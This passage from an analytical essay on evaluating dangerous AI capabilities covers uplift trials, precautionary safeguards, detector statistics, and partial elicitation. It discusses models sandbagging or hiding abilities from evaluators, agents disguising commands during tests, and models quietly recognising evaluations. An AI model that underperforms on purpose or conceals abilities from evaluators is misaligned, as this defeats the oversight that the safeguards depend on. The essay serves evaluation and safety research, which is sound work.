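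They suggest, for example, that the stand-in should have to explain more than 25 per cent of the variation in new results. This is a low pass mark, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5, and it leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Going from harmless tasks to the dangerous one also remains an extrapolation. A stand-in could predict performance on ten safe laboratory tasks and still fail on the dangerous one if its predictions depend on something the ten share but the dangerous task lacks.

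They also recommend comparing three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. This would show whether users add anything to the model's answers or merely pass them on. An assessor with only the combined score couldn't tell whether a low result came from a weak model or from people who used a strong one badly.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, so a separate trial for every release is unrealistic. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a formula to predict a new model's uplift from ordinary benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. METR similarly proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use in between.

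Fitting a formula like this requires results from many models, but few large trials have been run so far. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is relatively cheap once the participants have been recruited. Testing a weak, a mid-range and a strong model side by side would show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. A trial that gives everyone the latest models can't show this.

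## When is running the dangerous behaviour necessary for confidence?

Developers usually have to decide how to release a model before anyone could finish a laboratory trial with it. Whether they need to see the dangerous behaviour first depends on the decision. A reasonable suspicion that the model is capable of it is enough to justify adding safeguards, but developers need much better evidence to release the model without safeguards on the grounds that it isn't.

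### Safeguards on suspicion

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. The company's safety framework required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but the framework also required ASL-3 protections for models that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

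Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the evidence behind the decision to apply those protections to Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections. It was still evaluating the model at release and said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

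OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as High risk in biology and chemistry but says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent correctly answered four of ten biology questions that depend on a thorough literature search, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it failed the 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, and it did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols.

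OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, so several small improvements could together cross it. A developer that compares each model only with the last can easily miss this. If five successive models each improve by 10 per cent, none looks very different from its predecessor, but the fifth is 61 per cent better than the starting point. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI later classified its GPT-5 reasoning model in the same way, and NTI's *Risky Business* recommended the approach to other developers.

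Both companies also made inability claims about the same models. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent below its High threshold for hacking. A developer that takes precautions at one threshold must still argue that the model is below the next one, where the possible harm is worse.

### A threshold met in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) explains that the threshold requires the pace of progress to double from its baseline, and that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The doubling can be either observed or expected, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

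A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

Waiting for observed evidence would have been risky, because test scores start rising faster only after the research behind the improvement has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the same filing that it had recognised an acceleration only after it happened. Elicitation would not have solved this problem, since no contained test can reproduce the pace of a whole company's research.

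The dispute over Anthropic's previous assessment shows how difficult the opposite claim can be to establish. In August, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner and Beacon Bot, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unpublished figures, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

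The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure research progress that precisely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A developer that takes precautions doesn't have to know which side of the threshold it is on.

Outsiders can't properly check Anthropic's November decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner and Beacon Bot report that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. This secrecy is tolerable when a company declares that it has met a threshold, because a mistake would probably just lead to some unnecessary safeguards. It would be much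 harder to accept if the company were claiming that a model is safe.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### What a test result does to the odds

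Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. The developer has a detector, perhaps a probe or a stand-in task, that correctly classifies 90 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of harmless ones.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The detector would flag 180 of the dangerous models and 80 of the harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 69 per cent (180/260) chance of being dangerous. It would pass 20 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a 2.7 per cent (20/740) chance of being dangerous.

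Suppose the new model differs from those the developer used to build the detector, and the detector catches only half of the dangerous models of this kind. The detector would then pass 100 dangerous models along with the 720 harmless ones.

| Share of dangerous models the detector catches | Chance of danger after a positive | Chance of danger after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 56% | 12% |

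The lower hit rate only modestly changes the strength of a positive result, but makes a negative result more than four times less reassuring. The developer would have no warning, because the detector's output looks the same at either hit rate.

Whether 2.7 per cent is low enough depends on the costs. Safeguards are worth having when

p × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* is the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *c* is what they cost. If the safeguards cost a twentieth as much as the harm, the break-even point is 5 per cent. At 20 per cent, the developer should add safeguards before running the detector at all, and a positive result would not change the decision. Only a negative result could, and it would do so at 2.7 per cent but not at 12.

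For catastrophic harm, the break-even point could be far lower. If the safeguards cost a thousandth as much as the harm, the break-even point is a 0.1 per cent chance of danger. Even two negative results from detectors that are 90 per cent accurate and have unrelated errors would leave a 0.3 per cent chance, which is still above that point, so the developer should keep the safeguards.

### Where the hit rate comes from

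To show that a detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, researchers must test it on models they already know to be dangerous. Someone must have identified those models by another method, usually elicitation. The screening of image models was an exception because offenders had already made the harmful adapters.

The collection would also have to be large. In the example, the detector needs a hit rate of just over 96 per cent to bring the chance of danger after a negative result down to 1 per cent. To show that hit rate with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would have to run the detector on about 80 dangerous models without a miss. Eighty fine-tuned copies of the same base model would be much less convincing than 80 models from different families. Nobody has a collection like that of models that can help with biological weapons, and building one would itself be dangerous.

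Researchers could calibrate detectors on weaker models, which are safer to test. But weak models may have only part of a dangerous ability, and the full ability may look different inside a stronger model. Forecasts have a similar weakness, because researchers fit them to other models' scores. Researchers could check a detector by fitting it to older models and applying it to the next generation, whose abilities evaluators have since established. If the hit rate stayed high over several generations, developers would have some reason to trust the detector for one more. This reduces elicitation but doesn't eliminate it, since someone still has to test each generation eventually.

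Researchers could train a probe to predict how well models do at soil chemistry, car repair and dozens of other harmless subjects, then test it on subjects left out of its training. Success would be good evidence that the probe detects competence in general. It might still fail on pathogens, because developers treat hazardous subjects differently. They may filter the training data, train the model to refuse, or try to erase the relevant knowledge from it, and any of these could change how the model represents the subject. Researchers could test for this by applying the same measures to soil chemistry and checking whether the probe still works.

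Researchers can also train models to have a known ability and hide it, like the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. Josh Clymer discusses this option in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* They would set up one situation to represent the evaluation and another to represent real use, try to elicit the hidden ability in the first, and check whether the result predicts what the model does in the second. They would then repeat this with other models and situations.

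Clymer identifies three limits:

- Researchers make all these models underperform on purpose. A model that came to hide an ability by itself might do it in another way.
- A capable model might also underperform when researchers test the elicitation method, so they would first have to elicit its ability to do that.
- Researchers can check whether a method recovers an ability only up to a level they have already seen. They can't build a test around an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

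Clymer thinks a few very different examples of hidden ability would do much to address the first concern. The results so far support using varied examples, since *The Elicitation Game* found that circuit-broken models resisted elicitation better than ordinary password-locked ones.

These substitutes are more useful for showing that a detector fails than for confirming that it works. If a probe misses half of the models that are skilled at soil chemistry, nobody should rely on it to detect skill with pathogens. If it catches them all, its hit rate for pathogens is still uncertain, though we can make a better guess than before.

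### When failed elicitation bounds the risk

Eliciting the dangerous behaviour doesn't entirely avoid the calibration problem. A success establishes that the model has the capability, but elicitation also has a miss rate, which can be high. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. With better agent software, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it could try several times.

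Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no behavioural test can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found all of a model's capabilities, and later tools or training may reveal more. A model can also learn from its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might succeed after reading the right material.

Clymer is more optimistic and sets out what would have to be true for elicitation to provide an upper limit in a particular setting. He considers the people who might misuse a model separately from the model itself.

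For misuse, the evaluators must be better at getting dangerous help from the model than the attackers they represent. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably have more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try. If the team fails after a serious effort, lone terrorists would probably fail too. This conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve and keep the weights secure so that it can respond to what it finds.

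Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument in principle but think current evaluations don't meet its conditions. They doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state, and point out that once the weights are public, attackers have essentially the same opportunities as evaluators. No team of contractors can try everything that people might try with an open model over the next five years.

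The other part of the argument is that sandbagging is unlikely. A developer could argue that the model can't work out how to do it, that its scores follow the trend from earlier models, or that it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as expected. Sandbagging on only a few tasks would make the scores look odd, while sandbagging on many would give ordinary training more chances to remove the habit. When Clymer wrote the analysis, he thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. That is harder to argue now that agents have disguised commands during a test and models have recognised evaluations without saying so.

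Otherwise, the developer can fine-tune the model on similar tasks to remove any sandbagging. For the resulting score to be a good upper limit, three things must be true:

1. A model that would hold back on the final test would also hold back on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on one of the test tasks, training never gets a chance to correct it.
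2. The training penalises the model for holding back. It may not do so if the model learns by imitating people who are worse at the task than it is, or if human graders can't recognise its best work.
3. The penalty actually removes the behaviour. This could fail if good demonstrations are scarce, or if the model holds back so rarely that doing so barely affects its training results.

These conditions are most plausible when people understand the task well and can judge the answers, as with known types of software flaw. They are least plausible for an attack that no human has thought of, where Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest. The objection applies especially to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that its evaluators never found.

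For misuse, a developer only needs the remaining risk to be below the break-even point, so it matters less that no test can prove a dangerous capability is absent. The developer can make a narrow claim, such as that no attacker with $10,000 and three months could use the model through its public interface to complete a certain step. If a strong team tried hard and failed, that would support the claim, although no amount of testing would support the broader claim that the model can never help anyone.

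Some claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability need no elicitation. For a small model trained only on legal contracts, the risk may be below any reasonable break-even point before anyone runs a test. Elicitation becomes necessary when a model is so close to a threshold that other evidence can't show whether it has crossed it, and the developer wants to release it without the safeguards.

### What precaution costs

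If safeguards had no drawbacks, developers could apply them to every model and would seldom need to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic expected the classifiers it introduced with ASL-3 to block some legitimate requests and add a moderate amount of computation. It limited these drawbacks by aiming the classifiers at a narrow class of biological information and offering exemptions to vetted organisations. An established university laboratory may be able to get an exemption, but a student or a small company with no track record may find it harder.

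Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent without refusals thought it could particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Some of these people would use the model's biological knowledge for ordinary science, so a filter that stops an attacker may also slow their work.

Precautions are much more restrictive for a model with public weights. A developer can't put a classifier in front of a model that people run on their own computers, so the main precaution is to keep the weights private. This may explain why OpenAI treated two releases differently in the summer of 2025. For ChatGPT agent, it could add safeguards and leave open whether the model had reached the High threshold. For gpt-oss, released a few weeks later, it trained a version specifically to be good at hazardous biology, because it wanted to establish that the model was below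 the threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also depend on what the developer has promised to do. Anthropic's original policy required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, according to Semafor, but in February 2026 the company replaced this requirement with more flexible responses. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by early July.

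Flexible responses probably make a company more willing to admit that it has met a threshold. They also make the admission less useful to outsiders, who can't tell what the company will do in response. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for AI research, it was still evaluating the implications. The policy does describe plans for that stage, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats.

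### Stopping at the step that settles the decision

A developer that does need to elicit some of the behaviour can often stop well before the complete dangerous task. In partial elicitation, evaluators test the steps of a task one at a time and stop when they have enough evidence to make the decision.

Suppose experts identify a step that almost no attacker could avoid. To continue the earlier example with invented rates, 98 per cent of dangerous models can do this step, but so can 30 per cent of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If the break-even point is 5 per cent, the developer can then release it without the extra safeguards and without testing the remaining steps. If the model passes, the chance rises to 45 per cent. The developer can then add the safeguards and stop, or continue testing if the safeguards would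 be very expensive.

The 98 per cent figure depends on evaluators bringing out the model's full ability on that step. They should therefore give the model the same tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning they would have used for the whole task. Partial elicitation lets them skip some steps, but they should test the remaining ones just as thoroughly.

Evaluators can also vary how much of the work they do for the model. In 2025 OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent and earlier models could attack a simulated online retailer's network. The models were given only the goal, the goal and a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. None completed the attack with only the goal or with the plan, but they did so reliably with the code. A model that fails even with a plan is probably further from a dangerous ability than one that fails only without it. The success with partial code suggests that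 a skilled attacker who had already solved the hardest part might have benefited from the model.

OpenAI recorded which intermediate steps each model reached, so it could see progress before any model succeeded. It described the result as only a rough measure because it left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically. These models are long out of date, but the design would work equally well with newer ones.

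Outside testers at SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent a computer-based task in which success would have shown a reliable way to get around a control on obtaining pathogens. The agent only partly succeeded, but this and its other results were enough for OpenAI to add safeguards. The testers therefore did not need to develop a complete method, which someone could have stolen or misused.

Partial elicitation is less reliable when there are several routes to the same harm, because some routes may not require the step that evaluators chose. Stand-in tasks in general have this problem. Near misses are also hard to interpret, because a model that almost manages a step might succeed with a better prompt or a helpful document.

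Testing the steps separately also doesn't show how well a model can combine them. Multiplying the success rates for the steps gives only a rough estimate for the whole task. The model could do much better than the estimate if it notices and repairs its mistakes, or much worse if it builds on an early error. If the decision depends on that difference, evaluators need to run the task from beginning to end. For hacking, this means running a real attack on a simulated network, with suitable containment. For biology, evaluators can often use a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one, so they have much less reason to run the complete dangerous task.
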